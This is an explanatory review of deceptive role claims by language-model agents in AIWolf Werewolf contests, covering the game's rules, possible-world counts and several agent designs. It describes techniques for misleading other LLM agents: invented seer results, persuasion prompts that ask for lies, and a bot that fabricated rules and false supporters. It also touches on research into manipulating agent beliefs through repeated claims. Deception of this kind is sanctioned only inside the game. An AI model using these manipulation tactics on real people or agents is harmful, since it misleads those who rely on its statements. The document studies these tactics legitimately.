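# False role claims among language-model agents in Werewolf, and how an honest player should weigh them

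## The five-player game and what each player can know

Werewolf is a conversation game in which players have secret roles. The villagers, who are the majority, try to identify the werewolves, who try to stay hidden. Each day the players talk and then vote one player out, and each night the werewolves remove another. Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, created the original game, Mafia, in the 1980s, and Andrew Plotkin added the werewolf theme in 1997. Players have little to go on except the votes, the deaths and what other players say, which includes lies.

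Many of the lies are about roles. A role claim is a player's public statement about its own secret role, such as "I am the seer", and it may be true or false. When language models play, the other players read the claim as another line of text in a transcript.

Research on this kind of lying also draws on three related games. Mafia has the same structure as Werewolf, with gangsters instead of werewolves and usually a detective who investigates one player each night. In Avalon, players vote on who goes on a series of missions that hidden traitors can sabotage, and nobody is eliminated. In Blood on the Clocktower, almost every player has a different ability, and the moderator may give some players false information, so an honest report can still be wrong.

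### How a game runs

The main example throughout is the five-player game of the AIWolf contests, a Japanese series in which computer programs play Werewolf against each other. Two of the five players are villagers with no special ability. One is the seer, who chooses a player each night and learns whether that player is a werewolf. One is the werewolf, who chooses a player each night and removes that player from the game. The fifth is the possessed, a human with no ability who wins when the werewolf wins. (The contest's official rules site, AIWolfDial, calls this last role the "Madman".)

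The game opens with Day 0, which the organisers set aside for greetings. Only the seer acts that night (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024, *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs*), so the seer already has one result when Day 1 begins. On Day 1 the players discuss who the werewolf might be and then vote, and whoever gets the most votes leaves at once. That night the werewolf attacks one of the survivors and the seer, if still alive, checks another. In the morning the game server announces the victim and determines whether either side has won.

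The villagers' side wins by voting out the werewolf. The werewolf's side wins by reducing the villagers' numbers, but the contest's own documents define the threshold loosely. *AIWolfDial 2025* (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on that year's contest, requires the villager team to be smaller than the werewolf team. *人狼知能コンテスト 2024冬季国内大会自然言語部門の概要* (狩野, 渡邉 and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' Japanese report on an earlier round, requires only equal numbers. Neither wording can be a literal count of teams. If the possessed counted with the werewolf, a single mistaken vote against a villager on Day 1 would leave two against two, and the equal-numbers rule would end the game there. In practice, teams write agents for a second day on which the werewolf, the possessed and one player from the villagers' side are all still alive. This fits a count of werewolves against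 humans, with the possessed among the humans.

The first vote reduces the five players to four, and the attack reduces them to three. The attack cannot fail because the five-player game has no bodyguard. The second vote leaves two players, and if one of them is the werewolf, numbers are equal and the werewolf's side wins. The villagers' side therefore gets at most two votes and must vote out the werewolf by the second. Players win or lose as a team, so a dead seer still wins if the others vote out the werewolf the next day.

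### Why the possessed matters

The seer's check can't fully separate honest players from dishonest ones, because the possessed lies for the werewolf but shows as human when checked, as Sato and colleagues state. According to the AIWolfDial rules, the seer learns a player's "side", which would expose the possessed. The 2025 contest report explains more exactly that the seer learns a player's species, and that the possessed is of the human species. A "human" result therefore means that a player is not the werewolf, but the player may still be working for it.

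As far as the published rules show, the possessed is not told who the werewolf is. The 2025 rules list no ability for the role beyond sharing the werewolf's victory. The two also have no private channel, because the werewolves' "whisper" does not open when a game has only one werewolf, according to AIWolf (2023), the rulebook for the contest's other division. The state information that Sato and colleagues list for their agent consists of its number, its role, and who is alive or dead. Teams that build a possessed player therefore have it guess the werewolf's identity from what players say and who dies, and they have the werewolf guess who the possessed is in the same way.

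These two allies, then, can find each other only through public talk, in front of the people they are trying to deceive. The werewolf may kill its own helper at night without knowing it. The possessed may accuse the werewolf by accident. But if both reach Day 2 and recognise each other, they hold two of the three remaining votes and the last honest player can do nothing. For that honest player the practical upshot is that a false claim may come from someone who does not know the truth either, and who is simply adding noise. (The reasons each of them has for lying, and the timing of the lies, come in the next section.)

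### The AIWolf contests

The AIWolf project began in 2013 as an open platform on which developers could build Werewolf players, according to Makery's *Japanese chatbots impersonate werewolves* (2017). *Development of AI Wolf Server* (Toriumi, Kajiwara and colleagues, 2014) described the server that lets programs and people play each other. The yearly competitions began in 2014 according to Kano and colleagues, but in fiscal 2015 according to the Japanese report, when the contest ran at CEDEC, a large Japanese conference for game developers. There are two divisions. In the protocol division, agents exchange messages in a small artificial language (23 kinds of message in the 2023 rules), and win rate decides the result. In the natural-language division, they talk in ordinary English or Japanese, and human judges also rate how natural and consistent the talk is. The natural-language contest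 was part of an international workshop in 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2025. It used only five-player games until 2025, when the organisers added a 13-player game with three werewolves. Eight teams entered the five-player track that year, most of them with agents built on large language models. According to ACL's call for entries, *International AIWolf Competition 2026 and AIWolfDial 2026 International Workshop*, the 2026 contest keeps the five-player game, replaces the 13-player game with a nine-player one, and adds a track in which agents may speak at any time instead of waiting for a turn.

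In 2025 each agent could make four statements a day, or twenty among all five players. A statement could run to 125 characters, not counting spaces, or roughly 25 English words. One that addressed another player by name could run to 250 characters. The server cut off anything longer. An agent had one minute for each action, and the server treated a late answer as no answer. Within each round of talk every agent speaks once, in random order, so an agent might speak twice in a row or wait through eight statements by others. An impostor may well claim to be the seer before the real seer does, simply because the impostor was given an earlier turn.

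There is room in 25 words for a role claim and a result. There is not much room for an argument.

### How a language model takes its turn

Each team runs its agent on its own machine and connects it to the organisers' server, which requests a statement, a vote or a night action when one is due. The agent assembles a prompt, sends it to a language model, and returns the model's output. The output is a sentence or two of ordinary language for a statement, and a player's name for a vote, a check or an attack.

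Everything the agent knows has to fit in its prompt. Sato and colleagues include the general rules, some tips on play, the current state of the game, and a transcript of what players have said so far. In the example they print, the transcript runs from oldest to newest and ends with an unfinished line under the agent's own number, which the model completes. A further model call extracts reported votes and seer results from the transcript, and hand-written rules then determine whether the agent uses the model's sentence or a prepared one.

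*AIWolfDial 2024* (Kano, Sahashi and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent from Honda that replaces the transcript with a bullet-point summary of each player's claims, rewritten after every turn of talk, and adds a strategy for each role. The strategy for the possessed is to pose as the seer and confuse the villagers. For the vote, the agent gives the model its role, the day, the list of living players and the summary, but no advice on whom to suspect. When it plays the seer, it checks whoever looks most like the werewolf in the summary, and when it plays the werewolf, it uses the summary to look for the seer to attack. An agent from Hokkaido University instead keeps the transcript and adds its own earlier statements and thoughts, along with who has died and how.

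In all these designs, players get little information except from each other. Sato and colleagues point out that the server shows very little beyond who is alive. Players have to work out from the conversation who suspects whom, who has claimed what and who may be changing their mind, and up to two of the five players are on the other side.

### Public facts, private facts and claims

It helps to sort the information in the prompt by whether the game guarantees it. A **public fact** is something the game guarantees to everyone, such as the presence of exactly one seer among the five players or the death of a particular player last night. A **private fact** is something the game guarantees to only one player, such as its own role or, for the real seer, the result of a check. Anything else a player asserts about the game is a **claim**. "I am the seer, and B is a werewolf" contains two claims,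 either of which may be made up: a role claim and a reported result, which is what a self-described seer says it learned at night.

Players can differ in what they know about the same statement. If A really is the seer and has found that B is a werewolf, A knows that the accusation is true. C, D and E hear only a claim, which A cannot prove to them. B, as the werewolf, also knows that the accusation is true but will deny it.

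The server relays each statement to all players, so who said what is public knowledge. An agent can rely on "A claimed to be the seer on Day 1" as firmly as on a death. It cannot rely as firmly on "A is the seer", although the two sentences look much alike in a summary.

A death is public, but the dead player's role may not be. The 2023 protocol rules keep it hidden, and the 2025 natural-language rules do not specify whether it is revealed. Even if roles stay hidden, players in the five-player game learn something from a vote, because the game ends if they remove the werewolf. If play continues, everyone knows that the player they voted out was human, but not whether that human was a villager, the seer or the possessed.

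Players also have very unequal private information. The werewolf knows from its own role that the other four players are human, so it can tell immediately whether any reported result is accurate. A villager learns almost nothing about anyone else from its role.

### Counting the possible worlds

How unevenly can be put in numbers. Call a complete assignment of roles to players a possible world if the known facts allow it. An outsider who knows only the rules has five candidates for the werewolf, then four for the possessed, then three for the seer, and the two players left over must be the villagers. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible worlds, all equally likely if the server deals the roles at random.

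A villager knows its own role, so it must consider 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 worlds, one for each way to assign the other four roles (seer, werewolf, possessed and one villager) to the other four players. The seer starts with only 4 × 3 = 12 worlds, because once the werewolf and the possessed are placed, the remaining two players must both be villagers.

The seer now checks B. If the result is "werewolf", the possessed is one of the three unchecked players, so 3 worlds remain. If the result is "human", the werewolf is one of the three unchecked players and the possessed is either B or one of the other two, so 3 × 3 = 9 worlds remain. The two counts add up to the original 12.

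| Who is counting | What the game guarantees to it | Possible worlds | Players who could be the werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The number of each role | 60 | 5 |
| Villager | Also its own role | 24 | 4 |
| Seer, before any result | Also its own role | 12 | 4 |
| Seer, after "human" | Also that B is human | 9 | 3 |
| Seer, after "werewolf" | Also that B is the werewolf | 3 | 1 |
| Possessed | Also its own role | 12 | 4 |
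| Werewolf | Also its own role | 12 | 1 (itself) |

The possessed and the werewolf each have 12 possible role assignments to consider, as many as the seer has before its first result. The werewolf already knows that the other four players are human, so its 12 differ only in which human holds which role.

After a "human" result, B is the possessed in 3 of the 9 remaining worlds. The check has ruled out the worst possibility, that B is the werewolf, but has raised the chance of the second worst, that B is the possessed, from a quarter (3 in 12) to a third. Even a real seer therefore has reason to be wary of the player it has just cleared.

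A villager is in a worse position. Two of the four other players are on the werewolf's side, so before anyone speaks, any one of them is as likely to be an enemy as a friend. Suppose that E is a villager and A announces, "I am the seer, and B is a werewolf." The rules let a player of any role say this, so the rules alone leave all 24 worlds possible. If E takes both claims as facts, only 2 worlds remain, one in which C is the possessed and one in which D is.

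## How werewolves and possessed players use false role claims

When A announces that it is the seer and that B is a werewolf, A may be the real seer, the werewolf or the possessed. The werewolf and the possessed are on the same side, and if the village votes out the werewolf, the game ends and both lose. If the village votes out the possessed on Day 1, it has used one of its two votes on a human, and the werewolf can still attack that night. The possessed can therefore help its side even with a lie that draws votes to itself, but the werewolf has to avoid such lies.

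Werewolves and possessed players can both expect the real seer to speak early. Sato and colleagues call it a recommended tactic for the seer to reveal its role and result, and they note that the first day tends to decide the game with so few players.

### The three-player endgame

If the werewolf and the possessed both reach Day 2, they can outvote the last honest player. AIWolf developers call this a power play.

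The possessed does not always live to Day 2. If the village votes out one of the four humans at random on Day 1, the possessed survives the vote three times in four. If the werewolf then attacks one of the three remaining humans at random, the possessed survives the attack two times in three, so it reaches Day 2 in half of these games. A werewolf that knows who the possessed is will attack someone else, which raises the figure to three-quarters.

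Even on Day 2, the werewolf and the possessed may fail to work together, because the possessed still has to work out which of the other two players is the werewolf. If those two vote for each other, the possessed has the deciding vote, and without any other clue it will choose wrongly half the time.

The werewolf and the possessed have to identify each other from clues on Day 1. The werewolf knows a seer result is false if it accuses another player or clears the werewolf. If villagers never pose as the seer, whoever invented that result must be the possessed. The possessed can draw one similar conclusion, when a player claims to have checked it and found a werewolf. A real check would show the possessed as human, so that player is lying and, on the same assumption, must be the werewolf.

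A false result therefore also serves as a signal between two players who cannot communicate privately. The signal depends on a behavioural assumption, a belief that players of a given role will act in a certain way even though the rules do not require it. Some expert human players deliberately act against this assumption.

### Staying silent as a villager

The simplest lie is "I'm a villager". It is hard to challenge because two players really are villagers, so a third player making the claim doesn't contradict any specific player. It also includes no result that later events could disprove.

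The werewolf benefits if the possessed player poses as the seer. Two players then claim to be the seer and three, including the werewolf, claim to be villagers. As long as the village votes between the two seer claimants, it cannot eliminate the werewolf. The main danger to the werewolf is the seer's first check. A seer that picks its target at random has a one in four chance of finding the werewolf, which can then only deny the accusation.

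The possessed gains much less from silence. If neither liar contests the real seer, honest players hear only one seer claim and have good reason to believe it. A "werewolf" result then probably wins the game for them on Day 1, and even a "human" result narrows the search to three players. Contest teams usually make the possessed lie more actively. Watanabe and Kano's agent for the 2025 contest, described in *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (2025), always claims to be the seer when it is the possessed.

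### Claiming to be the seer first

Because the speaking order is random, the possessed player gets its first turn before the seer in half of all games. If it uses that turn to claim to be the seer, the real seer has to claim the role second and contradict it. But the possessed player must then choose its false result before hearing who else will claim the role or whom they will accuse. *Enhancing Dialogue Generation in Werewolf Game Through Situation Analysis and Persuasion Strategies* (Qi and Inaba, 2024) describes a program that draws both the target and the result of the false check at random and writes them into the possessed player's prompt.

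An early claim may itself look suspicious, and a liar has to plan for that reaction. *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, a participant's post about a different contest with two werewolves, describes a bot that at first always claimed to be the seer and accused a random player each day. Other bots called the early claim suspicious, and the developer added a line to the bot's script in response. This evidence comes from one developer's account.

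The bigger problem for a werewolf who claims to be the seer is that the possessed may make the same claim. Three players then say they are the seer, and only two say they are villagers. If villagers do not lie, those two are honest, and the village can aim both of its votes at the three seer claimants, one of whom is the werewolf. If the werewolf had kept quiet, the village would have been arguing over two seer claimants, neither of them the werewolf.

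### Counterclaiming after the real seer speaks

A counterclaim is a claim to a one-player role that someone else has already claimed. A liar who waits for the real seer to claim can contradict a specific result. Waiting also helps the possessed work out who the werewolf is. If villagers are honest, the first player to claim seer is either the seer or the werewolf, so the possessed only has to decide between two roles for that player instead of choosing among four players.

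A player who falsely claims to be the seer comes into direct conflict with the real one, and some contest agents have a rule for attacking rival claimants. When Watanabe and Kano's agent plays the seer, it first calls for votes against any living player its checks have shown to be a werewolf. If there is none, it calls for votes against a rival who claims to be the seer. A possessed player who draws those votes uses up one of the village's two chances to vote out the werewolf, but a werewolf who draws them may lose immediately. A counterclaim therefore makes most sense for the werewolf when the seer has already accused it and it has little left to lose.

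*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) includes the log of a larger game, with more than one werewolf, in which this kind of lie fails. The seer announced that it had found a werewolf. A villager pointed out that the accuser could be either the seer or a werewolf framing an innocent player. A second werewolf then claimed to be the real seer, and another player treated this as confirmation. The accused player died, but the game continued. With so few villagers left, an innocent player's death would have ended it, so the survivors could conclude that the accusation had been true. They believed the seer's next accusation, against the counterclaimer, and the villagers won.

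### Reporting a false "werewolf" result

A player who claims to be the seer on Day 1 has to report a result. If the possessed player makes this claim and picks a target at random, the target is the werewolf one time in four, the seer one time in four and a villager half the time. The consequences of the claim depend on which result the possessed player invents.

| Random target | Chance | If the possessed reports "werewolf" | If the possessed reports "human" |
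|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 1 in 4 | It endangers its ally, who may take it for the real seer | It protects its ally and shows the werewolf who it is |
| Seer | 1 in 4 | It turns suspicion on the seer, who knows that the claim is false | It does the seer no direct harm, and the seer still knows that the claim is false |
| Villager | 1 in 2 | It may cost the village a vote, but the villager knows that it is lying | It gives the villager a reason to trust it |

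In the five-player game, if a false accusation gets a player voted out, the game continues, which shows that the accused was not the werewolf and that the accuser lied. Being exposed does the possessed little harm, because the village has already wasted a vote and the werewolf knows whom to spare. A werewolf that made the accusation enters Day 2 as a known liar, which is safe only if the possessed is still alive to vote with it.

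The possessed can choose a target better than at random by listening to the discussion first. Watanabe and Kano's agent looks for both the seer and the werewolf when it invents its results. If it identifies a likely seer, it tries to turn the vote against that player. If it identifies a likely werewolf instead, it targets nobody, and if it identifies neither, it targets a random survivor. As the possessed in the 2025 contest, it tried 15 times to steer the Day 1 vote, and the village voted out its target 11 times. In the successful games, it typically claimed to be the seer at the start of the day, reported that the suspected real seer was a werewolf, and called for a vote against that player in its last statement. In the failed attempts, it often only hinted that someone seemed suspicious.

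The agent won 10 of its 15 games as the possessed (66.7%), while the other seven teams won 21.4% to 50.0% of theirs. Its lead could be partly luck. The win rates that Kano and colleagues published imply that the werewolf's side won 49 of the track's 120 games, or about 41%. A possessed player with a 41% chance of winning each game would win at least 10 of 15 about 4% of the time, so one such record among eight teams is not very surprising. Watanabe and Kano also did not test the same agent without its vote-steering function. As the werewolf, the agent used the same function with a different way of choosing its target, and won only 6 of 15 games.

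### Reporting a "human" result

When the werewolf falsely claims to have checked a player and found them human, the result is always correct, because everyone else is human. A possessed player who invents a "human" result is right by chance three times in four. Otherwise it has cleared the werewolf, which helps its side even more.

These reports are also very safe. Suppose a false seer has cleared B. If the village votes B out and the game continues, B was human, as reported. If the werewolf attacks B, B was also human, so the werewolf can arrange this confirmation itself. The report can be publicly disproved only if the village votes out B and B is the werewolf, which ends the game.

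False role claims mainly help werewolves and possessed players gain trust. Qi and Inaba give an example in which one self-declared seer accuses their agent, a villager, and another clears it. The agent concludes that the second must be the real seer because that result matches its role. It is right that the accuser is lying, but the player who cleared it could also be lying about being the seer, if the werewolf and the possessed player have both claimed that role and the real seer has not yet spoken.

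A "human" result, however, influences the vote less because it gives the village nobody to vote for. It is also a poor signal to the werewolf. Unless the possessed player happens to clear the werewolf, the claim sounds plausible, and the werewolf may take its ally for the real seer and kill it that night.

### Qi and Inaba's persuasive werewolf

Players who lie about their role still have to win the vote. In Qi and Inaba's 2024 design, the werewolf poses as a villager and uses its later turns to persuade the others to vote out a chosen target. Each statement takes two model calls. The first analyses the situation step by step and, from the third turn, also identifies the player who most threatens the werewolf. The second writes the statement, using a prompt that describes the model as a villager and requests a suitable reason to vote against the target, "even if it's a lie".

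The agent then makes three kinds of appeal in a fixed order, one per turn, each with three sample statements for the model to follow:

- The logical appeal argues from the target's conduct, for example that the player defends itself too strongly or has contradicted itself.
- The credibility appeal builds up the speaker. In the samples, the speaker has judged many Werewolf tournaments, has won several, or is a psychology expert who can read the target's eye movements. (The players are programs exchanging text.)
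- The emotional appeal uses feelings such as fear or sympathy. One sample calls the vote a painful decision that will let the other villagers live in peace.

In *Persuasion and effects to human players by the AI-based werewolf game player*, Zaitsu and Katagami (2022) earlier sorted persuasion in five-player games between people into similar categories: logical, emotional, and based on what they called meta-information.

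Qi and Inaba print one full game in which GPT-4o played all five roles with their system. The possessed player spoke first, claimed to be the seer and reported that the werewolf was human, a lucky result of the random draw. The werewolf and both villagers then claimed to be villagers. The real seer spoke last and correctly accused the werewolf. The werewolf then repeatedly called for a vote against the seer, and by the end of the day everyone except the seer voted that way. Qi and Inaba credit the werewolf's persuasion, but the possessed player's claim may have contributed as much, and a single game is not enough to separate the two effects.

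That night the werewolf attacked a villager. The program attacks the player it argued against during the day, or a random survivor if that player is already gone, so it did not spare its ally deliberately. On Day 2 the werewolf, the possessed and one villager remained, which should have been an easy win for the werewolf's side. The werewolf could have recognised its ally, because the possessed had falsely cleared it, but it spent the day arguing for a vote against the possessed. The possessed kept insisting that it was the seer and had found the werewolf to be human, then joined the villager in voting the werewolf out.

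Qi and Inaba take this partly as a sign that the model could resist persuasion. That seems generous, since one of the two deciding votes came from a player whose own side lost as a result. They also acknowledge that the system adapted poorly in roles other than the werewolf, particularly the possessed.

The contest results fit that second reading. As the werewolf, the agent won 7 of 11 games in English and 7 of 8 in Japanese, the best win rate of any team in both languages, though one more win in either would have put the runner-up level or ahead. As the possessed, with its random results, it won exactly half its games in each language, and at least one other team did better in each.

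### The villager who claims to be the seer

Much of the reasoning so far depends on villagers not posing as the seer. *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf* (Okada and Ito, 2025) describes an agent that can do this as a villager. In a Japanese contest earlier that year, Okada and Ito had found that every survivor's role could often be worked out by Day 2, and that no villager ever claimed to be the seer. Earlier studies of human play, some of Ito's work among them, had identified this false claim as a mark of expert players. They also found that experts use Day 1 to prepare their arguments for Day 2, while novices often reach Day 2 with little to argue from.

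The lie can help the village because it disrupts signals between the werewolf and the possessed. A werewolf that hears an invented result can no longer be sure its ally made it up. The werewolf may then spare a villager and kill the possessed, or reveal itself to an honest player on Day 2. The drawback is that the other honest players hear the false claim too.

In Okada and Ito's agent, hand-written rules decide what to claim and how to vote, and ChatGPT words the statements. The real seer always reveals itself on Day 1 and reports its result. With a preset probability, a villager also claims to be the seer and invents a result. The possessed behaves like the villager on Day 1 to hide its role, and the werewolf begins in much the same way. Any of these players that has invented a "werewolf" result compares it with what the others have reported. If it does not fit, the player withdraws its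 claim to be the seer and argues for a vote against someone else.

The rules for Day 2 center on the power play. A surviving possessed player infers the likely werewolf from the reported results, the vote and the attack. It then reveals its role to that player and asks for a vote against the third survivor. The werewolf looks for a survivor whose Day 1 results contradicted someone else's. If it finds exactly one, it treats that player as the possessed and reveals its own role. If it finds none, it assumes that both survivors are honest, claims to be the seer and tries to turn one against the other. A villager who thinks the possessed is still alive may claim to be the werewolf, hoping the possessed will help vote out the real one.

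When Okada and Ito ran the agent against itself, several players claimed to be the seer on Day 1. Villagers who made this claim misled both the possessed player and the werewolf. The agents also asked for votes against named players and gave reasons. Okada and Ito do not report how often any of this happened, and they state that they did not measure how much it contributed to winning.

The contest results were weaker. Under the team name GPTaku, the agent won 5 of 15 games as the possessed (33.3%) and 5 of 16 as the werewolf (31.3%). At the track's average rate for the werewolf's side, it would have won one or two more games in each role. Kano and colleagues warn that there were few games and that results also depend on which teams an agent plays with and against. On the villagers' side, the agent was close to average, winning 10 of 16 games as the seer and 16 of 30 as a villager. These figures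 do not show whether the villager's lie helped or hurt.

Okada and Ito blame the agent's inability to adapt. It often failed to notice that suspicion had turned on it, and repeated its claims instead of answering it. It also often misjudged whether to withdraw a claim to be the seer, and played badly after withdrawing one. The villager's false claim sometimes backfired when opponents responded well.

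Self-play may have hidden another weakness. In self-play, all five players followed the same rules, so when a possessed player proposed a power play, the werewolf was programmed to look for one. In the contest, the werewolf was usually another team's agent. If that agent had no such rule, the possessed player would have revealed itself without any benefit.

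## How a false claim changes what other agents say and vote

A player who falsely claims to be the seer has only one of the five votes. Even if the werewolf votes the same way, that makes two, so the liar usually has to persuade at least one honest player. Whether that happens depends on how the other agents respond to the claim once it is in their prompts.

### From one statement to a vote

Watanabe and Kano print part of a game from the 2025 contest in which such a lie worked. Shion, the possessed, announced that a check had shown Servas to be a werewolf. Benjamin, a villager, asked Servas whether he accepted this or would claim to be the seer himself, and said his silence was troubling. Shizue made a rival claim and cleared Benjamin. Benjamin then said that because Shizue had cleared him, he would vote for Servas. Shion finally told the fifth player, Maximus, that they might regret not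 voting for Servas now, and the village voted Servas out.

Benjamin's reason does not support his vote. On Day 1 a real seer has only one result, and Shizue's was about Benjamin. If Benjamin believed Shizue, Shion was lying and nobody had a real result against Servas. Shion's claim seems to have worked mainly by making Servas the topic of the day's discussion.

Once a false claim is in every agent's prompt, another agent comments on it, perhaps only to ask the accused player for a defence, and that comment goes into every prompt too. By the time of the vote, the accused player's name may appear many times in the text each model uses to choose the most likely werewolf.

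A voting prompt from Watanabe and Kano's agent in a 13-player game shows this build-up. According to the prompt's summary of the day, Minato claimed to be the seer and reported that Benjamin was a werewolf. Mizuki supported Minato and suggested voting for Benjamin, Takumi trusted Minato and wanted the same vote, and Yumi and Sakura were inclined to agree. Shunichi asked why Minato had chosen to check Benjamin, and Benjamin denied the accusation. Watanabe and Kano do not give Minato's role, so the claim may have been true, but none of the four players who agreed with Minato reported a result of their own.

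The agent prompts a model to pick out role claims from the conversation. The prompt includes a warning, with an example, that players sometimes repeat a seer's result. This should stop the model from recording a repeated result as a new claim, but the summary the agent uses for its vote still lists each supporter.

### Four accusers, one source

Suppose A says, "I am the seer, and B is a werewolf," and C, D and E each reply that B must be the werewolf. Four of the five players now accuse B, but only A claims to have checked B's role. If A made the result up, all four accusations are based on the same false claim.

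Someone who reads the log and knows only the rules starts with a one in five chance that B is the werewolf, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose, for illustration, that A is twice as likely to accuse B if B is the werewolf. A's accusation then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%. A reader who treats the other three accusations as three more independent checks doubles the odds three more times, to 16 to 4, and arrives at 80%. But if C, D and E would have repeated whatever A said, their accusations add no evidence and the chance is still 33%.

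Reports can fall anywhere between pure copies and fully independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for this: *k* reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent reports. Four reports with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) are worth four, four with a correlation of one half are worth 1.6, and four pure copies (ρ = 1) are worth one. The formula assumes normally distributed errors of equal size, so it is only a guide for a yes-or-no question such as whether a player is a werewolf. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the two-source rule in newsrooms similarly counts independent sources, not publications.

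Agreement can be evidence, for example if D noticed something odd about B before A spoke. The absence of a rival claim is also some evidence in A's favour, because the real seer would have a strong reason to object if A were lying. But that evidence comes from C, D and E not claiming to be the seer, and they add nothing to it by repeating A's accusation.

Some current models can weigh dependent reports very well when the prompt states how dependent they are. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 small problems, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that made three reports each. Any single report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly each source's reports depended on each other, so the researchers could compute the exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three single reports if their errors were independent. As the dependence increased,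 their worth fell to 1.70, then 1.27, and then 1 when the reports were pure copies.

The models were then told to count each source once. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in every case and became less accurate. The loss (0.044 in mean squared distance from the exact answer) almost equals the error built into the rule, which implies that both models had been nearly exact without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy on independent reports, but gained about as much on pure copies, probably because it had been overcounting them.

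A Werewolf agent has a harder job because nobody labels the statements in its transcript as copies. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that agents drawing on one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, both when they decided by majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. Noticing the common origin may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to separate papers about the same clinical trial. Neither experiment involved Werewolf, but both measured the error that a false seer needs other players to make, which is to treat repeated reports from one source as independent evidence.

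### Agreement and silence in the contest logs

For Werewolf itself, the evidence on repetition is weaker. Kano and colleagues, who organised the 2025 contest, read its logs and noticed conformity, with several agents in a row agreeing with one statement. They do not count how often this happened, separate true statements from false ones, or test whether the agreement changed any votes.

The agents may also have agreed without copying each other, since similar models may reach the same conclusion from the same transcript. Six of the eight teams in the five-player track used OpenAI models, and three of those used GPT-4o. Agreement reached this way isn't much more reliable than agreement from copying. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for agents that repeat the same unsupported reason and settle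 on a plausible wrong answer, and attributes it partly to shared training data.

In many of the logged exchanges, agents also left remarks addressed to them unanswered, repeated themselves, or ignored what others had just said. Sometimes they ignored a role claim. This does no harm when the claim is false, but when it comes from the real seer, the village loses its best information.

Kano and colleagues blame a poor grasp of the state of the game, or too little work on the prompts. In one of their examples, an agent complained that things were quiet before the day's first turn to speak. Benjamin's complaint about Servas's silence may have been a similar mistake, because the speaking order is random and Servas may not have had a chance to reply. The format probably also explains some of the unanswered questions. With four statements a day, a player may be asked a question in the last round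 after using their final turn.

Agents in the 13-player track talked less fluently and took less notice of context than those in the five-player track. The werewolves showed little teamwork, even though they had a private channel. The organisers suggest that the extra roles and players made the relationships too complex to handle by using language models in a straightforward way. They also say teams may not have tuned their agents for the format, which was new to the international contest. Only six teams entered the 13-player track, so some supplied two or three copies of the same agent to fill the seats.

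In earlier contests, the organisers saw some agents use a cruder way to get information, repeatedly pressing another player to name its role until it answered. Kano and colleagues compare this to prompt injection, in which text given to a model as reading material acts as an instruction. They again give no figures. An answer obtained this way may also be false.

### The bot that invented its own supporters

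The bot in *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* claimed to be the seer in every game and did more than wait for other players to agree. The following anecdote comes from the developer's own post, which has no date, control group or win rates.

When the real seer contradicted the bot, the developer had the bot claim that the game had two seers, that the other one was its neighbour, and that the two had confirmed each other. In another version, the bot claimed that the moderator had added it as a second seer. The developer had noticed that the other bots did not seem to know that a game can have only one seer.

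The bot also attributed its accusations to other players. Other bots had found its direct accusations suspicious, so it picked another player at random and told everyone that this player had made the accusation the day before. Other agents then read about two accusers when there was only one. When voting, the bot used a model to identify whom the group suspected and voted for that player, because voting differently from the group had also attracted suspicion.

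The developer writes that in tests against the default bots, the village almost never voted this bot out. In one game the bot was a werewolf, the real seer had caught it, and the other players were ready to vote against it. The bot told them it was the second seer, and they voted out someone else. A false claim to be the doctor, the role that protects a player at night, had failed earlier even when nobody else claimed that role. The developer took this as a sign that the models did not understand the game.

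The bot came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final. The developer noticed that the top teams gave their models summaries of what other bots had said instead of the raw messages, and thought that much of the bot's misdirection got lost on the way. Nobody tested that explanation. (Summaries can introduce errors of their own.)

### Positive and negative impressions

Watanabe and Kano ran a controlled experiment on what influences other models' votes. They had 13 copies of GPT-4o consider two staff training schemes, given the meaningless names Plan 000 and Plan 111. Four speakers argued for one plan by appealing to trust and shared goals, to create a positive impression, and four argued for the other by raising anxiety and doubt. The remaining five were neutral, knew nothing about either plan, and voted at the end. Each participant could speak up to five times, in random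 order.

In half of the discussions the question was which plan to choose, and in the other half which plan *not* to choose. The researchers also swapped the plans between the two groups of speakers. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, which made 80 discussions and 400 votes.

| Question | Plan named by the positive speakers | Votes for that plan | Votes for the plan named by the negative speakers |
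|---|---|---|---|
| Which plan should be chosen? | 000 | 88 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Which plan should be chosen? | 111 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Which plan should not be chosen? | 000 | 13 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Which plan should not be chosen? | 111 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The neutral voters followed the positive speakers when they had to choose something and the negative speakers when they had to reject something. Watanabe and Kano conclude that speakers do best when they match the tone of the question. The five voters in each discussion had read the same conversation, so the 100 votes in each row of the table are closer to 20 independent results than to 100, though the gaps are wide enough that this hardly matters.

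The bigger limitation is that the voters in this experiment had no hidden facts to uncover. They had only the speeches, and four speakers pushed the same answer in each direction. In a Werewolf game, a listener can check an accusation against its own role, a rival's result or a death in the night.

Werewolf players vote on whom to remove, so on this reasoning a negative tone should work better. Watanabe and Kano also preferred it after trial games between copies of their agent, but they give no figures for these games. They built the negative tone into the vote-steering function of their contest agent.

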